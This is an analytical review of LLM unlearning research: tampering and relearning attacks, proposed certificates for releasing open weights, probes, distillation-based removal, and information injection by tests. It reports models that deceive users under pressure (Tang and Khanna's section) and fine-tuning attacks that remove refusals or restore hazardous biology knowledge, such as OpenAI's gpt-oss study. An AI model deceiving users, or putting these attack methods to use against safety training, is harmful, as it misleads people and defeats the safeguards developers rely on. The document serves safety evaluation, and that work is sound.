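Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, show that the gap can appear suddenly. They worked with two models of 32 billion weights that often abandoned a correct answer when told to please a user who believed something false. They trained each model to give its own honest answer under that pressure, then tried to undo this using pressured questions paired with deceptive replies. The table shows how often one of the models, QwQ, asserted the false claim in at least one of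 three answers to new questions. Before unlearning, the rate was 71.1%.

| Training before the test | Attack on the adapter | Attack on merged weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | – |
| 10 pairs from the forget set | 65.2% | 2.2% and 3.3% |
| 25 pairs from the forget set | 85.7% | 88.3% |
| 10 pairs on unseen questions | 78.8% | – |
| 100 honest answers | 2.2% | – |

The unlearning had produced an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the original ones. In the middle column, the attacker continued training that adapter. In the last column, Tang and Khanna merged it into the model, as developers do when they publish weights, and the attacker then trained a new one. After ten pairs, the merged model looked safe in both runs. After 25, it was deceptive more often than before the unlearning.

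Even a budget of "ten pairs" is too vague. Only three of those ten showed the model giving in to a user's mistake, which is what nearly all the test questions measure. When all ten did, the adapter version reached 79.5%. Tang and Khanna also hardened the model by simulating an attack during unlearning. The hardened version stayed at 4.0% after training on ten forget-set pairs, but reached 72.9% on the same pairs when the attacker tripled the learning rate.

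These results show how little it takes to bring the behaviour back, but not how much more it would take to produce it in a model that never had it. As a substitute for such a model, Tang and Khanna trained the original QwQ on the same ten pairs. It became deceptive on 44% of the questions it had previously answered honestly. But the original QwQ already had the behaviour, and training it to deceive on those questions may be harder than on the rest.

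Developers of defences often test too few attacks. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers confirm only several hundred for the best defences. In their own tests, Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models. For each model and attack, the researchers used a search program to try 40 training settings. They kept the setting that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on a test of general knowledge by more than 10%.

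For every model, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly the model complied with harmful requests. Five of the 21 were Llama models with published defences, and Hossain and colleagues used the weights that the defences' developers had released. These defences train a model to refuse, so the result is only weak evidence about removal. But someone attacking an unlearned model could run the same search, and would succeed if any one run worked. A budget should therefore cover all the attempts together.

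### What OpenAI assumed about its attackers

OpenAI has provided the most detailed account of a developer choosing which kind of attacker to test against. Before the company released gpt-oss-120b, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training by reward), the ability to collect specialist data, and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. They excluded attackers who could train a comparable model from scratch.

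They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it expert datasets, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors to find. On one biology benchmark, the resulting model scored one point above o3, an earlier OpenAI model that had stayed below the company's "High" risk threshold. It scored below o3 on the others. On four outside tests, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points more than the open model DeepSeek R1 with browsing. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles. It scored below o3, and without hints it solved none of the exercises on simulated networks.

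Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with models that attackers could already get. That comparison is a sensible basis for deciding whether to publish, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI had removed anything. OpenAI had tried to keep some knowledge out by filtering hazardous biology from the pretraining data and roughly halving several other biology datasets. The obvious attack is to train the model on the missing documents. Wallace and colleagues say this might have raised the scores further, but they did not try it. They offer only indirect evidence: o4-mini, whose developers had not halved its biology data, did no better on biology than expected from its general ability. They infer that putting data back might bring no quick gains, but the result could equally mean that the halving had removed very little.

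Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) sets out a plan to release the company's Inkling models in stages, choosing each time "the most open option the evidence supports". The set of attackers the tests must cover can then grow as access widens, but the final stage still needs a certificate for published weights.

### A certificate in full

Attackers who could build their own model gain little from the release. If the tests leave them out, the attack budget can be capped at the cost of training such a model, which depends heavily on the model's size. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token. For the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens, that is about $2.3\times10^{22}$ operations. An H100, a common AI chip, performs perhaps $4\times10^{14}$ a second in practice, so training one of these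 models from scratch would take about 16,000 chip-hours, or $47,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. The attacker OpenAI imagined, with a million dollars, could pay for about twenty such training runs. The 300-million-token attack that those models withstood would cost about $26.

A reasonable limit for a model of that size is between those two figures. Here is a hypothetical certificate for such a model, whose developer has used unlearning to target its knowledge of dangerous biology and wants to publish the weights.

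| Term | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference model | Three models of the same design, trained in the same way on the same data, minus every document covered by a published list of topics |
| Access | All the weights of the released model, with freedom to train, edit, merge or compress them, but no earlier version of the model |
| Data | Up to 300 million tokens of any text per run, including the forget set but not the test questions |
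| Budget | $10,000 of computing at $3 per H100-hour for all runs together, with any optimiser and learning rate |
| Score | Accuracy of the attacker's best model on 1,000 unpublished four-choice questions |
| Bound | At every level of spending up to the limit, no more than 5 percentage points above the best result from the reference models with the same spending |

The budget pays for about 390 runs of the $26 attack, slightly more than the 360 that Hossain and colleagues gave each model. If the developer expects attackers to spend $1,000, the budget is ten times that amount. A smaller margin may be worthless. In the experiment on deceptive answers, an apparent success became a complete failure when the attacker had two and a half times as many examples.

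Because the tests are limited, passing them supports the claim but doesn't prove it. If even one attack within the budget raises the released model's performance well above the best that a thorough search achieves with the reference models, the developer has to withdraw or narrow the claim.

For a hosted model, the access entry would be "text from the finished product", and the budget would be measured in queries and accounts. The rest of the table would be much the same, although the developer might prefer a fixed limit on harmful answers to a comparison with a reference model.

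### Old threat models, stolen weights and convenient choices

Critics of this approach can point out that a threat model may become outdated while the model is still in use. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues placed existing frontier models well below OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity. Thirteen months later, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", the level above High. An attacker who can get help from a model like Astra is more capable than the attacker OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss, whose weights are already public.

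A comparison with a reference model holds up better over time than a fixed limit, because cheaper chips and better AI assistants also make the reference model easier to teach, so both sides of the inequality rise. The comparison gives less protection against a new technique for uncovering hidden knowledge, which would help only against the model that still has some. The developer of a hosted model can put an expiry date on the certificate and test again, but with published weights, all the protection has to come from the original margin. OpenAI compared its release with models already available, but Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases judged this way, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level without any clear jump.

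Theft is harder to answer, because a certificate for text-only access is worthless once the weights are stolen. If a company has a 5% chance of losing its weights in any year, it has a 23% chance of losing them within five. For a capability that could cause a catastrophe, this risk is a good reason to require the published-weights tests even if the developer never intends to publish. A developer who wants to keep such a capability for trusted customers can't pass those tests and has to rely on guarding the weights. For lesser harms, a text-only certificate may be enough if it states plainly that it ends when the weights leak.

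The best-supported objection is that developers will choose a class whose tests they can pass. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes publishing most of a model's weights while protecting a small part that matters for safety. It excludes attacks that bypass, replace or retrain the protected part because they cost much more than ordinary fine-tuning, and adds that a richer attacker could train a separate harmful model instead. But an attack can cost much more than fine-tuning and still cost far less than training a new model. For the 6.9-billion-weight model, an attack a hundred times as expensive as the $26 one would cost less than 6% as much as training a new model.

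METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods of OpenAI's study within limits that OpenAI set. It made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. Recommendations had to be feasible within 14 working days. The review also excluded actors with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology company that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the result. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed its threshold for High biological risk in advance. It did not disclose that threshold, which is the bound a certificate would state, though outsiders could see most of the other entries.

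METR suggests that developers show concrete thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before running the tests. Developers could do the same for every line of the certificate, and a regulator or standards body could fill in the access and budget entries itself. A shared set of attacks such as TamperBench also makes it harder for a developer to test only the attacks its model withstands. A class of attacks chosen for convenience is still useful if the developer writes it down. For example, *Gradient Immunity* names the attacks it excludes, so a regulator can ask how much retraining the protected part would cost and refuse the certificate if the answer is a few thousand dollars.

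## Whether passing one kind of test means passing the others

If no test on a model's weights can distinguish it from a reference model, no test on its text can either, because anyone with the weights can also generate the text. Developers mostly need the reverse inference, from text tests to fine-tuning tests, because text tests are easier to run. The toy model's shut gates show that a model could pass every output test and still fail after fine-tuning, but someone designed the gates to produce that result. The best experiment on whether trained networks behave the same way was set up to favor the output tests.

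### Two students of one teacher

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied a case where unlearning succeeds almost perfectly, judged by the model's outputs. They trained a model with 100 million weights on two billion tokens, half English and half Korean, and a reference model of the same design on a billion tokens of English alone. They then used distillation, training the bilingual model (the student) to imitate the reference model (the teacher) on both English and Korean text by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their next-token predictions. The divergence fell almost to zero.

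A second student started from random weights and learned to imitate the same teacher on the same text. Lee and colleagues now had three models with nearly the same outputs, only one of which had ever known Korean. (The second student had read the Korean text too, but only to learn how a model without Korean would continue it.)

They then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, or about eight million tokens, which is less than 1% of the Korean in the bilingual model's original training data. They repeated this with ten learning rates and compared the best result at each point. The student previously trained on Korean relearned it much faster than the other two models learned it, at every learning rate. The student that started from random weights learned it about as fast as the teacher.

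In arithmetic too, the student that had once been able to multiply and divide regained the skill fastest. The models had 300 million weights and trained for 1,000 steps on about 100 million tokens of English text and arithmetic problems. One model trained on all four operations, and the reference model only on addition and subtraction. After up to 1,000 steps of imitation, the relearning test ran for 500 steps on about two million tokens of English mixed with multiplication and division.

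Imitation had therefore suppressed these capabilities without removing them. The second student rules out the possibility that imitation itself makes a model easy to teach. But unlike the second, the first student had already trained on two billion tokens before the imitation began, and a model with more training may pick up any new language faster. Teaching all three models a language that none of them had seen would show how much of the gap the extra training explains.

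### A lower bound on the deficiency

The deficiency of a coarser observation with respect to a finer one is at least half the difference between their total variation distances (TV), where each TV is the distance between that observation's distributions under two possible training histories. Here the histories are "learned Korean, then imitated the reference model" and "never learned Korean". If the outputs had the same distribution under both histories, their TV would be 0, and a tester who saw only the outputs could do no better than guess. If the relearning curves never overlapped, their TV would be 1, and a tester who could retrain the model would always identify the right history. If both conditions held, the deficiency of outputs with respect to relearning would be 1/2, the highest value possible with two histories.

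The real outputs were close but not identical. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the divergence in nats. Suppose the student and teacher differ by an average of 0.0001 nats per token (an invented figure), and a tester samples one token at each of 200 positions in ordinary text. Then $D$ is 0.02, TV is at most 0.1, and the deficiency is at least 0.45 if the relearning curves never overlap. With 20,000 samples, the upper bound on TV rises to 1, so the argument no longer gives a positive lower bound on the deficiency.

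That calculation covers sampled text. The divergence measured in the experiment doesn't prove a bound for logits. The toy model with its gate at $g=0.01$ differs from the emptied table by only 0.00024 nats per answer, yet the right answer always has the highest logit. A student could have a similarly small but consistent trace in its logits. Testing this would require training many teachers and students from different random seeds and checking whether the students' logits have anything in common that the teachers' lack. The experiment does show that a close match in predictions, the goal of output-based unlearning, can leave a large difference in relearning speed.

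Lee and colleagues also measured the match on the kind of text used in training, and did not try to get Korean out of the first student with specially designed prompts. This can matter because *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) describes models that matched a reference on the phrasings used in training but still held facts that paraphrased questions could recover. Lee and colleagues' models were also tiny by current standards, and a larger model might hide a capability more thoroughly, or less.

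Imitation can also leave a trace that a probe detects, as it did in the small model that Rupa and Andy trained to imitate a "clean teacher".

### Distilling into a damaged copy

The student that started from random weights suggests a way to remove a capability. A developer can suppress the capability with an ordinary unlearning method, then train a randomly initialized network to imitate the resulting model. If the teacher were the toy model with its gate shut, the student would come to treat the four options as equally likely without ever learning the table's contents.

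Lee and colleagues distilled models that had been unlearned with three methods: gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and MaxEnt, which pushes the model's predictions on the forget set towards uniform. Distillation slowed relearning after all three, in some cases almost to the reference model's speed. The weakest result was for RMU on arithmetic. The RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems and only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems, while the MaxEnt teacher solved 1.3% and 80%. A student can learn whatever part of the capability its teacher still shows, so removal by distillation depends on how well the unlearning method suppressed the capability in the teacher.

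Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model. If $\theta$ is the unlearned model's weights and $N$ a set of random starting weights, the copy has the weights

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta+\alpha\beta N.$$

At $\alpha=0$ the copy of the unlearned model is undamaged, and at $\alpha=\beta=1$ it is an entirely random network. The copy is then trained to imitate the undamaged unlearned model until it reaches 95% of that model's performance on the retain set. A larger $\alpha$ makes this repair take longer but also makes the finished model slower to relearn the removed capability. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, the repair used about 35% of the original training data for the language models and 20% for the arithmetic ones. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced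 a model as resistant to relearning as one trained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

The noise probably destroys little. At those settings the copy's weights are $0.4\theta+0.06N$, and dividing by 0.4 gives back the unlearned weights plus $0.15N$. Lee and colleagues found that the amount of noise usually mattered much less than $\alpha$, and that shrinking the weights without adding noise ($\beta=0$) could also work. Most of the protection must therefore come from the repair, which rebuilds the network to match a teacher that shows no Korean. The slow relearning is good evidence of removal against an attacker who fine-tunes the model, but it doesn't show that the final weights contain no trace of Korean.

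UNDO was less successful on a larger model. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, an open model with two billion weights, to remove the knowledge tested by WMDP. They were limited to 300 million tokens for the repair, 0.015% of the model's original training data. With $\alpha=0.25$, the model relearned more slowly but lost about five points on MMLU, a trade-off that other methods roughly matched. With $\alpha=0.6$, its MMLU score ended at 25%, the same as guessing. Lee and colleagues expect a company with the full training data to do better, which is plausible but untested.

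### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Developers rarely match a model's outputs to a reference model's, so comparing the tests on models unlearned in ordinary ways is also useful. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, using eight unlearning methods to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved eight versions of the model per method and added one model that other researchers had published, for a total of 65.

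They attacked each model in eleven ways. Five changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model: two altered its hidden states, one deleted its least important weights (pruning), and three fine-tuned it. The table shows scores on WMDP's biology questions for the best version from each method. The last column is a score out of 10 for written answers, and this score reflects fluency as well as knowledge.

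| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
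| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |

In the table, no prompt attack raised an unlearned model's score above 39%, but tampering raised every model except TAR to at least 57%. Resistance to prompts was a poor guide to resistance to tampering. For example, circuit breaking did better than RMU against prompts but worse against tampering. If we rank the eight methods by their resistance to each kind of attack, the correlation between the two rankings is about −0.16, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Eight methods are too few to establish that there is no relationship, but a developer who chose between them by testing prompts would have learned little about how well they resist fine-tuning.

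Che and colleagues compared the best prompt attack with the better of two fine-tuning attacks across all 65 models. One fine-tuning attack changed all the weights, and the other trained an adapter. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 models. They then tested a prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which had kept its method secret from most of the other researchers. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 models.

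Che and colleagues report that 16 steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo the unlearning, although their attacks also include runs of 25 and 50 steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 excerpts from harmless biology papers raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. The exception was TAR, the method from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that simulates attacks during training, but the TAR model could barely write, so its resistance is not much of an achievement. Poor fluency can't fully explain that resistance, though, because gradient ascent damaged the model's writing just as badly, and tampering still raised that model's score to 67%.

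In a statistical analysis of the score gains, Che and colleagues found that three components explained 89% of the variation across the eleven attacks. They conclude that different attacks exploit related mechanisms, which would mean that a few well-chosen attacks could represent the rest. Two features of the analysis weaken this conclusion. First, all 65 models were made from one base model using eight methods, so they had few ways to differ. Second, they centred the gains but apparently did not put the attacks on a common scale. Fine-tuning often added 30 or 40 points where prompts added only a few, so the components mostly describe fine-tuning. A component that matters only for prompts could be part of the unexplained 11%.

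The success of prompt attacks correlated best with the results of pruning, fine-tuning on Wikipedia text and small changes to the hidden states, although these weren't the attacks that recovered the most. Fine-tuning on biology papers usually recovered more than the prompt attacks did, but its results didn't track theirs closely. It therefore gives a cautious upper estimate of what prompt attacks can recover, but doesn't help to identify which models are more vulnerable to them.

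Adding tampering results to prompt results raised the correlation with the worst-case prompt attack only from 0.77 to 0.83. When Che and colleagues switched from WMDP to the institute's own biology test and controlled for each model's WMDP score, most tampering attacks predicted very little. Pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text were somewhat more predictive.

### Do internal readings predict recovery?

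Testers could skip the fine-tuning attack if a model's hidden states predicted how it would respond. Goel and colleagues used linear probes to estimate "residual knowledge" and compared the estimates with the success of two attacks. Across three families of models, they reported correlations of 0.60 to 0.71 for fine-tuning and 0.45 to 0.56 for deleting a direction from the hidden states. A standard method for guessing whether a text was in the training data had a lower correlation with attack success in every case. If these are ordinary correlations, the probes account for 36% to 50% of the variation in the success of fine-tuning.

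Ataee and Triantafillou found a similar correlation, 0.65, between recovery and how much unlearning changed a model's sensitivity to its weights on the forgotten subject. With only eleven models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. They also say that a large change does not certify durable removal. In their data, larger changes went with more recovery, largely because the models that unlearning had hardly changed had nothing to recover.

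The largest study, *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), examined 398 public models that had unlearned 20 of TOFU's fictional authors. Its measure, J-Access, uses a middle layer's average effect on the final layer to translate the middle layer's hidden states into token scores, without training a probe. The researchers ask about a forgotten author without giving the name, then check whether part of the name is among the ten highest-scoring tokens. They count only questions where the model doesn't output the name. On their scale, the reference model scores 0 and the original model scores 1.

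The median unlearned model scored 0.69, and 85% of the models scored higher than the reference model. Song and colleagues then fine-tuned each model in a varied subset on some of the forgotten authors and tested it on the others. They gave the reference model the same training so that they could subtract what it newly learned.

| What J-Access was compared with | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Steps until half the original model's performance returned | −0.70 |
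| Share of answers recovered, beyond the reference model's | +0.35 |
| The same, among models that had passed TOFU's output test | +0.18 |

A high reading therefore meant a fairly quick recovery. A broader version of the reading, which also checked for words from the answers, was better at predicting the share of answers recovered. Its correlation with that share was 0.71 when Song and colleagues compared models within each method and pooled the results. But neither version could predict which facts would return. The version they had chosen in advance for this test scored 0.504, and guessing would score 0.5.

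Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning mostly blocks a path that many facts share, and that training on a few facts reopens it for all of them. The toy model behaves this way. Measuring $g$ would predict how soon the forbidden facts come back, but $g$ would be the same for all 1,000 of them.

### Why a correlation is weaker than sufficiency

Sufficiency requires a simulation that works under every history. A correlation between two scores depends on which models are included.

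A collection that includes many clumsily unlearned models will show a decent correlation, because both tests detect the worst failures. But a regulator mostly needs help with models that have already passed the output tests, and among those the correlation fell to 0.18 (last row of the table). If both scores followed bell curves, about 37% of the models in the safest tenth by J-Access would still be in the worse half for recovery, compared with 26% at a correlation of 0.35 and 50% if the two scores were unrelated.

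A correlation can also disappear once developers start training for a good score. Song and colleagues added a penalty for high J-Access readings to an unlearning method. As they increased the penalty from zero to its highest setting, the average reading fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of answers recovered by fine-tuning, which J-Access was supposed to predict, rose from 28.3% to 38.7%. Sufficiency can't fail in this way, because anyone with the logits can sample text from them, whatever the developer did to the model.

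The results of Che and colleagues rank attacks by how much they recovered. An attack that brought every model to 71%, including models that never learned the biology, would beat the best prompt attack on every unlearned model in their table, but it would provide no evidence of what any of them had learned. Blackwell's order instead ranks observations by how well they distinguish the histories, so establishing it requires reference models, which this comparison lacked.

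The two orders can also disagree in the other direction. Fine-tuning did worse than the institute's prompt attack on five models. This doesn't contradict the order of access, because someone who has the weights can run both attacks and keep the better result. The theorem covers everything such a tester could do, while the experiment compared particular attacks. A developer who wants fine-tuning tests to stand in for prompt tests should therefore include the prompts, both before and after fine-tuning.

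### What probes and fine-tuning each miss

Probing and fine-tuning can each miss a hidden capability that the other finds. A probe misses the knowledge hidden by the toy model's early gate, but fine-tuning opens that gate. Suppose instead that each fact has its own gate after the look-up. Fine-tuning on ten facts then opens only those ten gates, so the model still fails on the other 990, but a probe can read all 1,000 answers.

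A model can pass a test that decodes its hidden states and still fail one that fine-tunes it. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge through methods related to RMU. Decoding their hidden states layer by layer did not reveal the knowledge, but fine-tuning on a few samples from the forget set, or on related text, restored it in full. Fine-tuning on biology also restored knowledge of cybersecurity, and vice versa, which suggests that a single mechanism blocked access to both. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, so a tester who tried only that would have passed these models.

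The evidence for the second failure, in which a probe detects what fine-tuning misses, is weaker. Rupa and Andy edited a four-layer model so that it no longer completed a secret sentence. When they fine-tuned the model for 50 steps on background text that did not contain the secret, its probability of giving the secret never rose above 0.26%. A probe still separated the secret from the controls perfectly, and one step of training on the secret itself restored it. But with only one secret in the model, a probe can succeed just by recognising the words, as Rupa and Andy acknowledge elsewhere in the paper. They also do not report how many steps a model that had never seen the secret would need to learn it.

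A model can pass a probe test and still produce the forbidden output. In Pythia-70M, Rupa and Andy deleted the direction that a probe used to recognise memorised text at one layer. The probe's advantage over its control at that layer fell from 64 percentage points to 16, but the model recited the texts almost as readily as before. The signal the probe detects is partly separate from the mechanism that produces the text, so a low probe score at one layer cannot replace prompting the model to see whether it still recites the text.

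Running both tests would catch the early gate and the 1,000 late gates, but both tests would fail if, for example, every fact had its own gate *before* the look-up. Probes would find nothing, and training on ten facts would leave the other 990 hidden. The tester would need a relearning test on the hidden facts themselves.

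## Whether a test finds knowledge or supplies it

A relearning test that trains the model on the hidden facts gives it the answers the test is meant to detect. Testers can account for this by comparing the result with a reference model's, but they often don't have one. They fine-tune the unlearned model, or put an optimised prompt before the questions, and if the score rises, say from 30% to 60%, they conclude that the model still had the knowledge. But if the training data or the prompt supplied the answers, the score would also rise in a model that had lost the knowledge.

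In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Zhili Feng, Yixuan Even Xu and colleagues argue that popular tests of unlearning have this flaw.

### Learning how the questions work

In their simplest experiment, Feng, Xu and colleagues used Phi-1.5, a small open model that cannot have learned about TOFU's invented authors because it was released before TOFU. They made 2,000 multiple-choice questions about these authors, ten for each, then trained the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly. If the model had been through unlearning, a tester would have taken the same rise as a sign of recovered knowledge.

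The model may have learned the right answer format, or that right options tend to be worded differently from wrong ones. It may also have learned something about the authors the questions are about. The paper treats each question as being about a different person, but there are ten questions about each author. If the 500 training questions were a random sample, more than 90% of the other questions would be about an author who also appeared in training. Splitting the questions by author, so that no author appears in both sets, would rule this out.

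WMDP has patterns that a model can exploit. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on its biology questions, where guessing scores 25%. (*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports 42%.) When O'Brien and colleagues showed three large models the answer options without the questions, the models still scored between 50% and 55%. An attack that taught an unlearned model only to prefer long answers could therefore look like a partial recovery.

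Weak evidence suggests that real attacks do this. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) looks at 28 of WMDP's cybersecurity questions. The correct option was the longest in 11 of the 21 questions on which an attack raised accuracy, but in only one of the other seven. With so few questions, a gap at least this large in that direction would arise by chance about one time in eleven.

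The format of the fine-tuning data also affects the result. Feng, Xu and colleagues took one model that had unlearned biology from multiple-choice questions, using NPO, and another that had unlearned it from running text, using RMU. They then fine-tuned each on retain-set material in both formats. Recovery generally took fewer examples when the format matched the one used for unlearning. Matching data may be better at undoing the suppression or at teaching the model to take the test.

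O'Brien and colleagues tested how much practice with the multiple-choice format raised their own models' scores. They trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, with the relevant biology screened out, and each gained only about two points on WMDP. But the pretraining data for both models already included millions of similar exercises, so a model with less practice might gain more.

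### What a hundred tokens can hold

A prompt can also supply information. Łucki and colleagues optimised a 100-token prefix on fewer than ten questions. When they put it before every question, an unlearned model scored nearly 55% on WMDP's biology section. Feng, Xu and colleagues asked whether the prefix could have contained the answers.

The model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so a token can carry $\log_2 32{,}000\approx15$ bits, and 100 tokens can carry about 1,500. The answer to a four-choice question takes 2 bits, so the answers to 55% of 1,300 such questions take $1{,}300\times2\times0.55=1{,}430$ bits, slightly less than 100 tokens can carry.

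That figure is too high, because it ignores guessing. A model that knew 40% of the answers and guessed the rest would score $0.4+0.6\times0.25=55\%$, and 40% of the answers take only 1,040 bits. A cleverer code needs far fewer. Imagine a numbered list of answer sheets, all filled in at random. Most are about 25% right, but a few do much better by luck. For $n$ questions, the chance that a given sheet is at least 55% right is roughly $2^{-nR}$, where

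$$R=2-h(0.45)-0.45\log_2 3\approx2-0.993-0.713=0.294.$$

Here 0.45 is the permitted error rate and $h(p)$ is again the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. The formula comes from rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory about approximate copies. With 1,300 questions, the chance that a random answer sheet is good enough is about $2^{-382}$. A list of $2^{382}$ random sheets will probably include one that is good enough, and giving its position in the list takes about 382 bits, or 26 tokens.

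So the prefix had roughly four times the capacity it needed, which makes the concern about capacity stronger than it is under Feng, Xu and colleagues' estimate. But capacity only limits how much information the prefix could hold. To use the number, the model would need the list of answer sheets, which no language model has, and something would also have to put the right number into the prefix.

### What ten examples can teach

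The search for the prefix used the answers to fewer than ten questions, the models' weights, and some random choices. If neither those answers nor the weights contain information about the other 1,290 or so answers, the prefix can't contain any either, however long it is. A score well above chance on the other questions must therefore come from the weights or from something the questions have in common.

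Ten answers hold at most 20 bits, far fewer than 382 but enough to pick one rule out of a million, such as "choose the longest option" or "answer as an expert would". *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in a simplified learner. If a model already has several ways of doing a task, one example may be enough to show it which to use. Averaged over the possible answers, one four-choice question can remove at most 2 bits of uncertainty. A single answer can remove more than its own length in bits, according to the paper, but this is true only of a lucky, surprising answer.

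Łucki and colleagues search for a prefix that keeps the unlearned model's hidden states close to the original model's. The original model knows the answers, so the prefix could supply them. A stricter test would leave the original model out of the search.

Feng, Xu and colleagues conclude that optimising a prompt can inject knowledge of the forget set. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the WMDP biology test until it overfitted, then optimised a prompt prefix on that model using seven of the questions. Adding the prefix to every question raised the score of the ordinary Llama model, which had not been trained on the test, from 39.9% to 53.8%.

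The experiment doesn't establish that. The score rose by about 180 correct answers, although the search optimised the prefix on only seven questions. The overfitted weights contained the other answers too, but nothing in the search favoured a prefix that passed them on. The prefix may have helped the ordinary Llama model use biology it had learned in pretraining and never unlearned, or made it favour longer options. The experiment lacks a control in which the prefix is optimised on the ordinary model with the same seven questions. If that prefix raised the score as much, the memorised answers would have played no part.

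O'Brien and colleagues provide better evidence, because they attacked models that had never read the dangerous material. They optimised a change to the models' hidden states so that the models answered 32 questions correctly, then tested the change on other questions. The attack was surprisingly effective on multiple choice. It failed when the models had to rate the text of each option without seeing the others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice questions.

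The results of Feng, Xu and colleagues fit this explanation. With an optimised prefix, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when they compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but 26.3% when it wrote out its answer. Strong tests can therefore supply something, but the evidence suggests that it is more a skill at choosing between options than the facts themselves.

### A budget for each test

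Feng, Xu and colleagues propose two principles, including *minimal information injection*, the principle that a test should add as little information to the model as possible. This rules out putting the answers in the prompt, or treating a high score as proof of hidden knowledge when the model has just been trained on the same answers. They also want testers to state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may add.

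The simplest way to limit how much information a test could supply is to count the bits that the trained weights can hold. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can close up to half of a performance gap. Ten 16-bit weights can hold 160 bits. Even if those bits encoded the answers as efficiently as possible, they would raise a guessing model's score to only about 44% on 1,300 four-choice questions. If an attack that trained ten weights raised the score to 55%, it could not have done so just by storing unrelated answers, although it could still have taught the model a rule.

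For ordinary fine-tuning, which changes billions of weights, capacity is too loose a limit to be useful. Donoway and colleagues measure what the model actually absorbs. Let $\ell_i$ be its loss on training example $i$ just before it trains on that example, and $L$ the finished model's average loss on new examples. The *excess description length* is

$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\ell_i-L).$$

In the toy model with its gate shut, the loss on each answer starts at 2 bits. If training on ten facts opens the gate, the loss on new questions, $L$, falls almost to zero, so the model has absorbed about 20 bits (the EDL). It can then also give the other 990 answers, which are worth 1,980 bits. If the table is empty, training on ten unrelated facts doesn't help with new questions, so $L$ stays at 2 bits and the EDL is zero. If a model can answer many new questions after absorbing only a few bits, this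 therefore suggests that it already had the knowledge, unless the questions share a pattern. Ten examples that teach a model to choose the longest option would also produce a large improvement from a few bits.

Compressing a model by a fixed rule tests for hidden knowledge without supplying any answers. Four-bit storage undid the unlearning in one of Fan and colleagues' models, and *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that it tends to restore forgotten knowledge more generally. Compression also damages what a model knows. It lowered the original model's verbatim recall score on MUSE's news articles from 58.4 to 34.2, so testers should compare the compressed unlearned model with a compressed original.

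A blog post, *reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, repeats the experiment on the TOFU dataset with a reference model. After RMU, the average probability of the right answer was 0.067, below the reference model's 0.104. Storing the model's weights in four bits raised it to 0.649. This was the author's first AI safety project, and the post misstates the number of authors in the dataset, but such a large increase is hard to explain unless the answers were still in the weights.

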